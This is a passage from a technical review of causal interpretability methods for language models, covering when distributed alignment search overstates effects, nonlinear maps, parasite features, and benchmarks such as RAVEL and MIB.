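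Directions found without training are better evidence. Summed over the sites and excluding indirect object identification, swapping along the difference of means had 0.88 times the effect of whole-state patching, and swapping along the average gradient had 0.93 times. Swapping along the direction halfway between the two had 2.11 times the effect. Mixing two directions that each have about the same effect as whole-state patching is therefore enough to produce a much larger effect, as in the two-coordinate example.

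The first-order theory is less accurate here than at the last state. At 4,894 sites, at least one DAS run exceeded the theory's predicted maximum, mostly through attention. The comparisons with whole-state patching use measured effects, so they don't depend on the theory.

### A check to report beside a learned effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for anyone who reports the effect of a learned direction:

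1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, alone or in its best combination, with a confidence interval.
2. Divide the learned effect by it. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the training loss selected, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
3. If whole-state patching has no clear positive effect but the learned direction does, don't treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

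They also recommend repeating the swap with frozen attention. The whole check takes at most five runs of the edited model per test pair and no training. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-0.5B. The last row uses the sentence "I heard the doctor use the word vaccination and I felt very", and the others use the movie review. Effects are fractions of the total effect.

| Site | DAS | Whole state | Ratio | Share of the DAS effect removed by freezing attention |
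|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 3% |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 17% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 89% |
| Last state before the output | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 0% |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | – | 88% |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | about 0 | – | 12% |

At "sweet" in layer 8, intervening on the learned direction has about as much effect as intervening on the whole state. At "very", the learned direction has a similar effect (0.49), but the whole state has almost none. A ratio below 1, as in the first row, is not evidence against a direction, since the whole state may carry more information than a single direction can.

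The check measures the size of an effect and can't establish whether the direction is the right one. In the copying network from the debate about interpretability illusions, the disputed direction has the same effect as the whole state, so it passes with a ratio of 1. The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 has a ratio of 1.14, although Makelov and colleagues had good evidence for it from the components that write to it and read from it. A ratio above 1 is therefore a reason to discount the extra effect, but not to reject the direction.

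Whole-state patching is also a suitable reference only when the swap is predicted to produce the source's own answer, as in CausalGym. In the addition task, swapping an intermediate sum should produce an answer that is correct for neither input, so the effect of patching the whole state can't serve as a standard for the learned swap. The same limitation applies to many of the most informative uses of DAS.

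It is harder to deal with signals that cancel each other at the same site, a possibility raised in the debate about GPT-2's MLP. Tanyel and Ayvaz reply that only the net effect reaches the output. That is a good reason to measure a site's contribution by patching the whole state, but it doesn't prove that the site carries no information about the variable. They leave open whether an effect beyond that of the whole state counts as an illusion.

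Most studies of DAS report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) instead of log odds, as do benchmarks such as RAVEL and MIB on most of their tasks. IIA can hide how much larger the effect of DAS is than that of whole-state patching, because it can't rise any further once a swap gives the predicted answer every time. But at 8,800 of the 16,489 sites where DAS had the larger effect, its IIA was also significantly higher.

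### The CausalGym ranking again

When Tanyel and Ayvaz applied the comparison to CausalGym, they also found that its released code swapped the token positions of the base and the source. The error had no effect on the ten tasks where these positions coincide, but on the other 19 the code sometimes read the wrong token.

They corrected the code and repeated those 19 tasks on the five smallest models they could compare, with up to 410 million parameters. The median score for the difference of means rose from 58–78% of the whole-state score to 96–98%, and probes reached 96–100%. They also retrained DAS, and its median score was still 1.9–3.7 times the whole-state score.

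DAS therefore still ranks first, but it leads because its effect is larger than the one the network itself produces at these sites. The difference of means and the probes already transfer nearly all of the network's own effect. A benchmark that ranks methods by the size of their effect will favour whichever method exceeds the network's own effect by the most.

Some of the original conclusions hold up. Arora and colleagues used DAS to trace how Pythia-1b chooses between "any" and "some" in sentences such as "No consultant that has helped the taxi driver has shown any". They found that information about the negation moves from "No" to "that", then to the second "has", and finally to the main verb. Whole-state patching shows the same path.

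But the DAS map also shows strong effects at the first word after the information has moved to other positions. In layers 6 to 8, swapping the learned direction at the first word produced 1.1 to 1.4 times the total effect, while patching the whole state produced at most 0.06 times. Freezing attention removed at least 97% of the DAS effect. Someone with only the DAS map could easily conclude that the model still relied on the first word in those layers.

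### A sentiment direction that scored 109.8%

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues looked for a single direction that separates positive text from negative. They found candidates using the adjectives in simple movie reviews, then swapped the coordinate along each one between positive and negative reviews that used new adjectives. A score of 100% means that the logit difference moves to its value for the other review. In Pythia-1.4b, the best score was 109.8% for DAS, compared with 73.9% for the difference of means, 71.1% for logistic regression (a linear probe) and 0.4% for a random direction.

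Their version of DAS maximised the logit difference itself, so its loss had no target value. Even so, the 109.8% is not a clear case of overshooting, because training and scoring used different interventions. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the code trains the direction by swapping it only at the adjective, then computes the published score by swapping it at every position in a layer. Patching the whole state at every position gives exactly 100%, so that is the right reference for the score, but the training never directly rewarded exceeding it.

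The excess may also be noise. When Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the code on Pythia-1.4b, they got 114.7%, with a 95% confidence band from 85.0% to 137.4%. Across seven models, with only 22 to 28 test prompts each, the band included 100% in six and lay below it in one. Pythia-410m, which scored 198.8%, is a doubtful case because its band included 100% only with a small-sample correction that they chose after seeing that model's first result.

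The difference of means produced most of the effect without any training on the model's outputs, so the loss can't have inflated its score. The original claim that sentiment directions affect the model's answers therefore doesn't depend on the last ten percentage points. Tigges and colleagues also tested the DAS direction on real movie reviews, where swapping it at one layer flipped 53.5% of the answers, compared with 0.6% for a random direction. But DAS's lead over the other methods is not good evidence that it found a purer direction for sentiment. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the sentiment direction has a causal role but argues that one direction may not be enough, because how a word is used may also affect how a model represents its sentiment.

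## Whether a wrong hypothesis can pass the test

A learned swap can have a believable effect size and still support the wrong algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) compares only final answers, so a false hypothesis passes if training finds an edit that produces the answers the hypothesis predicts. This risk depends largely on how flexible the alignment map is.

The alignment map φ is the invertible function that re-expresses a hidden state in new coordinates. In DAS, φ is a rotation, and its inverse turns the coordinates back into a hidden state after the swap. The definition of causal abstraction allows φ to be any invertible function, including ones that bend or rearrange the space of hidden states.

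### Maps of any shape

Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that this freedom makes the test empty. For any network that performs a task and any algorithm that solves it, some invertible map makes every swap agree with the algorithm. The proof needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs lead to different hidden states at every layer.
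- At every layer, each possible answer has at least one hidden state that leads to it.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the right order, with a coordinate to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

These assumptions are fairly mild for a language model. Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random weights and unlimited numerical precision gives every input its own hidden state with probability 1. Some language models have tokens that are never the top choice, whatever the hidden state, but this seems to be rare.

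The two-neuron "and" network can illustrate the proof. It outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂, which equals 1.28x₁ + 0.60x₂, is above 1.8. Suppose a proposed algorithm first computes D, which is 1 if the inputs differ and 0 if they match, and then outputs "true" if x₁ = 1 and D = 0. This algorithm solves the task, but the network only takes a weighted sum of its inputs and does not compute whether they match.

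No linear swap can change D in the way the algorithm predicts, as two pairs of inputs show:

| Base | Source | D after the swap | Algorithm's answer | Sum before the swap | Sum needed after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | true | 1.28 | above 1.8 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | false | 1.88 | 1.8 or less |

The source minus the base is (−1, 0) in both rows. The change a linear swap makes depends only on this difference, so the swap must change the sum by the same amount in both rows and can't raise it in one while lowering it in the other.

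An unrestricted map does not have this problem. We can number the four inputs from 1 to 4 and choose a φ that writes an input's number in both coordinates. The hidden states for (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) then become (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4), respectively. For the base (1, 0) and the source (0, 0), swapping the first coordinate gives (1, 3), which no input produces, so we can choose which hidden state the inverse of φ maps it to. Since the algorithm outputs "true" here, we pick an unused state with a high sum, such as h = (2, 2). For the base (1, 1) and the source (0, 1), the swap gives (2, 4) and the algorithm outputs "false", so we pick an unused state with a low sum, such as h = (−1, −1).

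Doing this for all 12 pairs of different inputs brings IIA to 100%. In the other four pairs, the base and the source are the same, so the network gives its own answer, which is correct.

The general proof works the same way. Each new coordinate identifies the whole input, so any mixture of base and source coordinates determines the algorithm's answer. The map sends each mixture to an unused hidden state that leads to that answer. There are always enough unused states, because countably many inputs can form only countably many mixtures, while uncountably many hidden states lead to each answer. The map is in effect a lookup table of the algorithm's answers, and the network only has to be able to produce each answer.

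### Perfect scores on untrained models

The theorem doesn't show that training can find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues trained nonlinear maps using reversible residual networks, which are neural networks with an exact inverse. They could make these maps more powerful by adding or widening layers.

They first returned to the equality task. With linear maps, IIA for the two equalities had fallen sharply by the third layer, but with a ten-layer nonlinear map it was nearly perfect at all three layers. How deep into the network the equalities seem to stay separate therefore depends on the kind of map. On a network with random weights, the most powerful map they tried scored above 80%.

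The one exception was the algorithm that stores the identity of the first object. It scored about 50% with every kind of map, although the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were not powerful enough. Whatever the reason, using a nonlinear map does not guarantee that a false hypothesis will pass.

The second task was indirect object identification. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named in the sentence. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, of which only the two largest learn the task. Nonlinear maps reached 100% IIA on untrained models of every size. They also worked on the two small models after training, though less well. Training may have made the hidden states of these models so similar in direction that the maps could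 not easily separate them.

The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training, and linear maps came close only at the end.

The theorem doesn't cover the untrained models, because they can't do the task. Yet after the swap they gave correct answers that they could not give on their own, so the learned map must have supplied part of the ability. A researcher who saw only the IIA would have concluded that an untrained network carries out the algorithm.

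### The non-linear representation dilemma

Allowing only linear maps assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, which isn't always true. Some recurrent networks, for example, store positions in concentric layers. A linear search could miss a variable that such a network uses, leading a researcher to conclude that it is absent. A nonlinear search might find the variable, but it might also succeed if the variable weren't there. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for a higher IIA.

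Researchers had the same argument about probes, since a powerful enough probe can learn to compute a property instead of reading it from the hidden state. Some proposed training the same probe on meaningless labels for comparison, and others proposed reporting how accuracy grows with the probe's complexity. According to Sutter and colleagues, researchers never settled the question.

IIA also can't easily show which assumption about storage is right. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear maps' scores rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy, while the eight-layer map scored about the same throughout. This makes the linear maps look more trustworthy, an intuition that Sutter and colleagues share but say they can't justify formally. They also note that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so these maps too may have learned some of the task. They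 advise deciding case by case and using linear maps where there is independent reason to expect linear storage.

Most researchers still choose linear maps. Muratore and Mathis (2026) say in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that they do so because a successful nonlinear alignment is weaker evidence. Their choice makes sense only if a wrong hypothesis is much less likely to pass with a linear map.

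### Random weights and scrambled answers

There is some evidence that a wrong hypothesis can pass the test. In the equality networks with random weights that Geiger and colleagues tested, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) rose above chance only as the networks got wider. *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search* (2026) reports that IIA reached 0.64 when the hidden layer was 256 times as wide as the input. A plausible reason is that a very wide random layer happens to have some directions that separate matching pairs from non-matching ones, and others that change the answer.

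*Sanity Checks* also repeats Geiger and colleagues' BERT experiment on entailment and negation, at layer 9 with 256 dimensions per variable, and adds several cases in which DAS ought to fail:

| Network | What the swaps should produce | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Trained BERT | The answers of the entailment-and-negation algorithm | 0.95 |
| Trained BERT | The same answers, shuffled between examples | 0.51 |
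| Trained BERT | Answers based on two random yes-or-no variables | 0.50 |
| BERT with random weights | The answers of the entailment-and-negation algorithm | 0.36 to 0.39 |

The 0.95 is the best of three runs, and the other two scored 0.87 and 0.89. The range for random weights covers subspaces of 64, 128 and 256 dimensions.

These results rule out the most basic failure, in which a rotation can fit anything. But the tests on trained BERT are easy to pass, because shuffled answers and random variables have no relation to the inputs and no method could predict them on new examples. The training loss is more informative. It ended at 77 for the real algorithm but stayed at 680 for the shuffled answers and 2,373 for the random variables, so the rotation could not even memorise the training examples in either of those cases. *Sanity Checks* acknowledges that these hypotheses are obviously wrong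 and that a plausible wrong one would be a harder test. One plausible rival, the word-identity algorithm, had already scored 0.96 in BERT.

The random network's IIA is close to 0.33, which is worse than guessing would score on a balanced yes-or-no question. This may be because IIA was calculated as an F1 score averaged over the two answers, instead of as accuracy. A network that always gives the same answer to such a question has an accuracy of 0.50 but an average F1 score of 0.33.

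Another experiment in *Sanity Checks* gives a less reassuring result. It replaces BERT's trained weights with random ones from the top down, starting with the classifier that produces the answer:

| Parts with random weights | F1 on the task | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.999 | 0.952 |
| Classifier | 0.760 | 0.947 |
| Classifier and layer 11 | 0.333 | 0.682 |
| Classifier and layers 10–11 | 0.333 | 0.699 |
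| Classifier and layers 9–11 | 0.333 | 0.551 |
| Classifier and layers 8–11 | 0.333 | 0.517 |
| Classifier and layers 7–11 | 0.333 | 0.350 |

*Sanity Checks* counts this as a pass because IIA falls as more layers are randomised. But with the classifier and the top one or two layers randomised, BERT can no longer do the task, and IIA is still about twice what it is in a fully random network. If each row used a newly trained rotation, as seems likely, training found a rotation that produced the predicted answers in a network that could not do the task. The intact lower layers still distinguished the inputs, and interventions still changed the output of the random upper layers.

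### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can exploit this combination in an undamaged model. The argument uses two directions in the hidden state. A discriminating direction separates the inputs into two groups, for example by the gender of a sentence's subject. Moving the state along a steering direction changes the output in a regular way, for example from "is" to "are". Even if the network never connects the two directions, a swap can connect them by measuring how the source and the base differ along the discriminating direction and then pushing the base along the steering direction. The paper calls the result a parasite feature.

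For example, they imagine adding one neuron to a normal English language model. The neuron is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one, and it has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves as before. A swap along a direction halfway between this neuron and the model's direction for verb number would still let the subject's gender control the verb.

A parasite feature resembles Makelov and colleagues' mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction, which Sutter, Yao and colleagues regard as a special case. But the network may use both directions of a parasite feature on ordinary inputs. For example, it could use the gender direction to choose between "he" and "she", and the direction for verb number could be active whenever the subject is plural. The model may therefore often reach the edited state from other inputs, so a check for unnatural states could miss the problem.

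### When a linear map can create one

For any invertible linear map, a swap of one coordinate has the form

h′ = h + (r · (h_source − h)) w

The swap measures the difference between the source and the base along r and moves the base along w. These directions are the same in a rotation but can differ in other linear maps, as long as r · w = 1. A parasite feature uses the discriminating direction as r, with w chosen so that each unit of difference along r moves the base by k units along the steering direction.

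The number k must be large enough that a swap between the two groups always changes the answer, but small enough that a swap within a group never does. Suppose a model adds two-digit numbers, and one coordinate of its hidden state is between 0.9 and 1.1 when the sum requires a carry and between −1.1 and −0.9 when it doesn't. Along a second direction, all natural states lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Pushing a state above 1 along this second direction adds 10 to the model's answer, and pushing it below −1 subtracts 10.

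A swap from a problem with a carry into one without a carry changes the first coordinate by at least 1.8. To always add 10, the swap must move the steering coordinate from as low as −0.5 to above 1, so 1.8k must exceed 1.5. A swap within a group changes the first coordinate by at most 0.2. It must not move the steering coordinate from 0.5 to above 1, so 0.2k must be below 0.5. Any k between 0.83 and 2.5 meets both requirements.

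The theorem states this condition in general form:

(m + t) / 2δ < g / s

Here t is the threshold for changing the answer, m is the largest absolute value the steering coordinate takes naturally, and g is the smallest distance between a natural value and a threshold. The two groups lie beyond δ and −δ along the discriminating direction, and s is the largest difference within a group. In the example, the left side is 1.5/1.8 = 0.83 and the right side is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. If the condition holds and the two directions are not parallel, some invertible linear map passes the test perfectly. The proof also assumes that the network gives the algorithm's answers without a swap.

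A rotation has no k to adjust. If the two directions are perpendicular, swapping along the direction halfway between them transfers only half of the difference along the discriminating direction. In the example, this would leave the steering coordinate between 0.4 and 1.6, so some swaps would add 10 and others would not. The theorem for rotations therefore requires the groups to be much further apart, with a margin δ greater than m + t. In the example, m + t is 1.5 and δ is only 0.9. The theorem also limits how much the states in each group may vary along both directions.

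### Feminine subjects and plural verbs

In their experiments, Sutter, Yao and colleagues rotated the whole state, applied an invertible linear map to the first two coordinates, and then swapped only the first coordinate. Adding the linear map to the rotation lets r and w differ, but only within a plane.

They first trained swaps on a rule that no English speaker follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. According to this rule, "The man next to the counter" should continue with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". In Pythia-1b, the richer map produced a strong effect on new test pairs at many layers, and plain rotations a weaker one. They then repeated the experiment on two other models. The table gives the change in the log odds between plural and singular verbs, at the best layer for each kind of map:

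| Model | Rotation | Rotation with linear step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-medium | 2.53 | 2.46 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 2.83 |

A score of 2.53 means the swap multiplies the odds by about 13. A swap for genuine number agreement in Pythia-1b scored 4.3, which multiplies them by about 74. In GPT2-medium, the rotation did slightly better than the richer map, so a plain rotation can apparently find parasite features too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues leave open why the models differ.

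This false rule would not mislead anyone in practice. A researcher could reject it without any swaps, because a competent model continues "The woman next to the counter" with "is". For the same reason, the rule falls outside the theorem, which requires the network and the algorithm to agree on ordinary inputs. Still, the experiment shows that a swap can transfer a real difference between inputs to an unrelated output.

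### The carry in two-digit addition

A parasite feature is more dangerous when the hypothesis is plausible. The interpretability benchmark MIB proposes that a language model adds two-digit numbers much as people do on paper, with a variable that records whether to carry a one. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't, so copying the variable from the second problem into the first should change the answer to 81.

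Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of these sums right, but researchers had been unable to find the carry using rotations. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found an apparent carry variable with their richer map, most clearly at layer 20. By the usual standard, this would count as a discovery made with a better tool.

They then trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by a number from 1 to 9 instead of 10. It succeeded on at least 96.6% of swaps for every number. No sensible method of addition has a carry worth 7, so the success with 10 is poor evidence that Llama uses a carry there.

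They also deleted the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found. Llama's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random two-dimensional subspaces left it at 99.1% on average. This is good evidence that the model can add without the subspace, although later layers can sometimes make up for a deletion. It is weaker evidence about whether Llama uses a carry earlier. Feucht and colleagues could already swap the finished sum in this model after the MLP in layer 18, so a carry would probably no longer be needed by layer 20.

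As a third check, Sutter, Yao and colleagues moved hidden states to points all over the learned plane and recorded how the output changed. For both the gender rule and the carry, the two groups of prompts differed in position along one diagonal, but the output changed along the other. For genuine number agreement, the singular prompts already lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and the plural prompts in the region that produces plural ones. With a genuine variable, a state's natural position should match its effect in this way.

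These checks are necessary because the definition of a parasite feature is partly informal. It requires the two directions to be "causally independent", which Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge is hard to define in a neural network. English grammar gives a reason to expect gender and verb number to be independent, whereas the argument about the carry depends on the experiments. Even if the feature at layer 20 is a parasite, Llama could still represent the carry in a nonlinear way that the map did not capture.

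### Several algorithms for one network

Even after a spurious map is ruled out, more than one algorithm may fit the network. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. According to Sutter and colleagues, they found that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with several different subspaces of it. Philosophers and statisticians call this non-identifiability, meaning that the evidence does not single out one explanation.

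One reason is that IIA, as Muratore and Mathis point out, uses only the answer that the algorithm gives after a swap and ignores the steps that lead to it. Their method doesn't need an algorithm. For multiple-choice questions with four labelled options, the researcher lists the labels and states that a swap should transfer the position of the source's answer. Training then uses the frozen model's own probabilities as targets. On MIB, the method does about as well as supervised training with the same amount of data and computation.

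This is convenient for finding a subspace, but it also means that a high IIA for one variable isn't evidence for one account of how the model finds the answer over another account that predicts the same answers.

### Which precautions catch which errors

Limiting the map to a rotation would have prevented the false finding about the carry, and it rules out D in the "and" network. It did not prevent the gender rule from having a sizeable effect in GPT2-medium. A strict limit also misses any variable that the network stores in a more complicated way. Sutter, Yao and colleagues therefore recommend richer maps when simple ones fail, as long as researchers check whether the result is a parasite.

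Tests on new inputs catch lookup tables, because a table has no entries for them. When Sutter and colleagues tested their nonlinear maps on names absent from the training data, IIA was low. They argue that this kind of generalisation should be central to judging an alignment. Sutter, Yao and colleagues likewise cite Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, among those who want researchers to focus on whether results are robust and generalise. Requiring generalisation is a good reply to the theorem about unrestricted maps, since a perfect fit to known inputs would no longer be enough to pass the test.

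Testing on held-out data is a weaker safeguard against parasite features, because they can generalise well. In another experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, Sutter, Yao and colleagues used sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and trained a swap to make the topic control the sentiment, with entertainment counted as positive and food as negative regardless of the adjectives. On nouns and adjectives that were not in the training data, the swap still made the intended label about 37 times as likely relative to the other one. Llama also distinguishes food from entertainment when the words are new, and pushes towards "positive" or "negative" also affect it on new sentences, so a swap that links topic to sentiment still works on them.

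A false rule of the same form is a better control for this error. If researchers can train an intervention to make the carry worth 7 as easily as 10, or to make a sentence's topic determine its sentiment, then success with their hypothesized rule is weak evidence for it. Arora and colleagues' control tasks apply the same idea. The false rule has to be about as easy to fit as the hypothesized rule. Shuffled answers are harder to fit, so they are too weak a control.

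## Whether a subspace holds one variable and works on new inputs

A swap that makes the model place Paris in Asia instead of Europe may copy more than the continent. If the subspace holds everything the model knows about a city, swapping in values from a Japanese city will also make the model say that people in Paris speak Japanese. To show that the subspace holds only the continent, researchers also need to test prompts on which the swap should not change the answer, such as questions about language. They also need to test cities and wording that were absent from training, because a subspace that works only on its training prompts may just reflect those prompts.

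### Changing one fact about a city

*RAVEL* introduced a benchmark with both kinds of test. The base prompt might be "Paris is in the continent of" and the source "Tokyo is a large city". Replacing the base's values in the continent subspace with the source's, at the last token of the city's name, should make Llama 2 7B answer "Asia". If the base is "People in Paris speak", the same swap should leave the answer as "French".

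The dataset covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with four to six attributes for each. A city has a country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. The researchers kept the 2,800 items and the prompt templates that Llama 2 7B handled best, so its accuracy before any swap was 94 to 97%. They tested each method once on new items with familiar templates and once on new templates with familiar items.

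The Cause score is the share of swaps that produce the source's value when the prompt asks about the target attribute. The Iso score (short for isolation) is the share that leave the answer unchanged when the prompt asks about another attribute. The Disentangle score is the average of the two. An edit with no effect would have a Disentangle score of about 50, because its Iso score would be near 100 and its Cause score near 0.

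Ordinary DAS trains only for Cause. The *RAVEL* researchers proposed multi-task DAS (MDAS), which also trains the subspace to leave the other attributes alone:

L = L_Cause + (1/m) Σ L_Iso

The sum runs over the m other attributes. Each L_Iso term is the cross-entropy loss after the swap, with the base's own value of that attribute as the target. The table shows Disentangle scores at the best layer, averaged over the five item types.

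| What the method swaps | New items | New templates |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components (directions of greatest variation) | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Subspace from an adversarial linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Neurons chosen by a learned mask | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| The same, with multi-task training | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Subspace from DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
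| Subspace from MDAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Only the methods trained on the effects of swaps did clearly better than an edit with no effect, and most of those were only slightly better. MDAS improved on DAS by changing other facts less often. When the edit targeted the country of new cities, the DAS subspace had a Cause score of 84 and an Iso score of 30, so it usually changed other facts about the city too. MDAS raised Iso to 83, but Cause fell to 66.

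For verbs, MDAS lost too much Cause in this trade. On new verbs, it had an Iso score of 90 and a Cause score of 9, so intervening on its subspace had almost no effect. For the past tense, Cause fell from 92 with DAS to 1 with MDAS, plausibly because Llama computes both "kicked" and "kicks" from the identity of the verb and has no separate variable for the past tense at that point. The Disentangle score of 49.5 doesn't reveal this failure, which is a good reason to report Cause and Iso separately.

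Every supervised method had trouble separating some pairs of attributes, notably country and language, and latitude and longitude. Language and continent were easier to separate. Because the methods had different training objectives, the difficulty probably comes from how Llama represents these facts. But they all searched for linear subspaces at a single token, so the attributes might be separable in some other way. The results also depended on the layer. The country subspace from MDAS had a fairly high Cause score from layer 8 onward, while its Iso score rose from about 50 at layer 8 to 80 at layer 16.

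### More tasks and more models

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) puts RAVEL's questions about cities into a larger benchmark. Its track for locating variables also includes multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects, science questions from the ARC dataset, two-digit addition and indirect object identification. It tests Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-0.5B and GPT-2 small, though not every model on every task. Mueller and colleagues leave out prompts that a model answers incorrectly.

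For multiple-choice questions, the proposed algorithm first finds the position of the right option and then looks up its label. Suppose the base input labels its options A to D and the fourth is right, while the source input labels them P to S and the second is right. Swapping in the source's position should produce "B", the base's second label, while swapping in the source's label should produce "Q". The position swap is a stricter test than those in CausalGym, where the target is always the source's own answer.

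The table gives interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) in percent for Llama-3.1-8B, first at the best layer and then averaged over layers. For the middle three methods, a learned mask selects which neurons, components or features to swap.

| What the method swaps | Position, color questions | Position, ARC | Country | Language | Carry in addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace from DAS | 91 / 77 | 84 / 74 | 64 / 58 | 70 / 63 | 65 / 54 |
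| Neurons | 73 / 66 | 82 / 69 | 59 / 53 | 64 / 58 | 58 / 47 |
| Principal components | 74 / 53 | 83 / 72 | 54 / 48 | 57 / 53 | 56 / 37 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 65 / 58 | 67 / 55 | 57 / 50 | 57 / 55 | 55 / 38 |
| Whole state | 68 / 46 | 72 / 47 | 53 / 47 | 57 / 47 | 45 / 35 |

DAS did best throughout this table. Mueller and colleagues find this unsurprising, since only DAS learns its directions from the algorithm's predictions. Neurons and sparse autoencoder features are more useful to compare, because the same kind of mask selected both. The autoencoder features did no better than the neurons, perhaps partly because an autoencoder reconstructs a state imperfectly, so a swap through it adds error.

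The scores for country and language overstate how often the swaps work. Half of the tests call for no change, so an edit with no effect would again score about 50%. If the DAS subspace for country passed all of the no-change tests, its 64% would mean that only 28% of the other swaps worked. The results for answer position are much stronger evidence that DAS found a separate variable.

Every method did poorly on the carry. Gemma's scores were at chance, and its best layer reached 35% with DAS, compared with 43% for neurons. Llama did somewhat better, perhaps because its tokenizer encodes a two-digit number as one token, while Gemma's encodes each digit separately. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may store it nonlinearly. Later work with a richer linear map found an apparent carry variable in Llama, but this does not settle the question.

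For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the measure is the squared error between the logit difference the algorithm predicts and the one the network produces. DAS had an error of 2.20 for the position of the repeated name and 2.08 for the name itself. Swapping whole attention heads gave errors of 2.45 and 2.82, so the heads already partly separate the two signals.

### A competition on the same benchmark

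*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) is the organisers' report on a public competition based on MIB. Only one team entered the track for locating variables. It submitted two extensions of DAS, one that passes the rotated features through a tanh function and another that uses a small neural network instead.

With tanh, the best-layer scores on Llama-3.1-8B rose from 64% to 79% for a city's country, from 70% to 79% for its language and from 83% to 89% for its continent. The score for the carry stayed at 65%. The neural network did no better than tanh on the questions about cities, although it can represent more complicated functions.

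Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible map may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, and they cite the proof by Sutter and colleagues that an unrestricted map can fit any algorithm. But they also write that the team applied the small network only during training. If the swap in the final test was linear, the proof doesn't apply to it, and the small network may just have helped training find a better subspace. That would be plausible, because Mueller and colleagues had not searched exhaustively for good training settings. Repeating the training with a false rule would help decide between these explanations.

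### Using different algorithms for different inputs

An IIA of 70% could mean that a hypothesis is right about most inputs, or that it is a misleading account of the network which often predicts the right answer. Pîslar and colleagues address this by looking for groups of inputs on which a hypothesis works. They start with subspaces that DAS has already found, one for each candidate algorithm, and then assign inputs to algorithms:

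1. For each algorithm, swap every pair of inputs in both directions. Give the pair a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how many of the two swaps succeed.
2. Rank the inputs by how well they do with all the others, and add them to a group in that order for as long as the group's average stays above a chosen IIA.
3. Keep the algorithm with the largest group, remove that group's inputs, and repeat with the rest.
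4. Assign any remaining inputs to a trivial algorithm that goes straight from input to output.

The share of inputs outside the trivial group measures how much the combined hypothesis explains. Raising the required IIA usually lowers this coverage.

One test of the method used GPT-2 small, trained to evaluate expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". The network could work from the inside outwards, or it could first rewrite the expression as "X or not Y". At layer 10, combining two hypotheses about how the network handles X covered 75% of the 64 possible inputs with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, while neither hypothesis alone covered more than 50%.

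This gain is smaller than it seems because the method scores swaps only between inputs in the same group. If the groups contained 32 and 16 inputs, they would account for 1,280 of the 4,096 ordered pairs, or 31%, compared with 25% for the group of 32 alone. The method doesn't test the combined hypothesis on swaps from one group to the other.

### Finding out where a hypothesis fails

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, use a similar division to improve the hypothesis. They link two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions, then search for a large group, or bucket, with at least 98% of the possible links. The search starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs in turn and adds whichever input keeps the group most densely linked. They then train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to, using human-readable labels or sparse autoencoder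 features.

They demonstrate the method on GPT-2 small, which they trained to compute

answer = (a and b) or c

where a, b and c are comparisons between tokens, each true half the time. They began with a hypothesis that had only one variable, the answer. At a position before the last one, a DAS subspace for the answer had an IIA of about 78%. The inputs fell into two buckets, one where "a and b" is false and one where it is true.

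This is the expected result if the subspace holds only c. Swapping c would then fail only when "a and b" differs between the two inputs and the source's c is false. If a, b and c are independent, that happens for 3/8 × 1/2 = 19% of pairs, leaving an IIA of 81%. The bucket where "a and b" is false is informative because the answer there depends entirely on c. When "a and b" is true, the answer is always "true", so a swap can succeed without moving any information.

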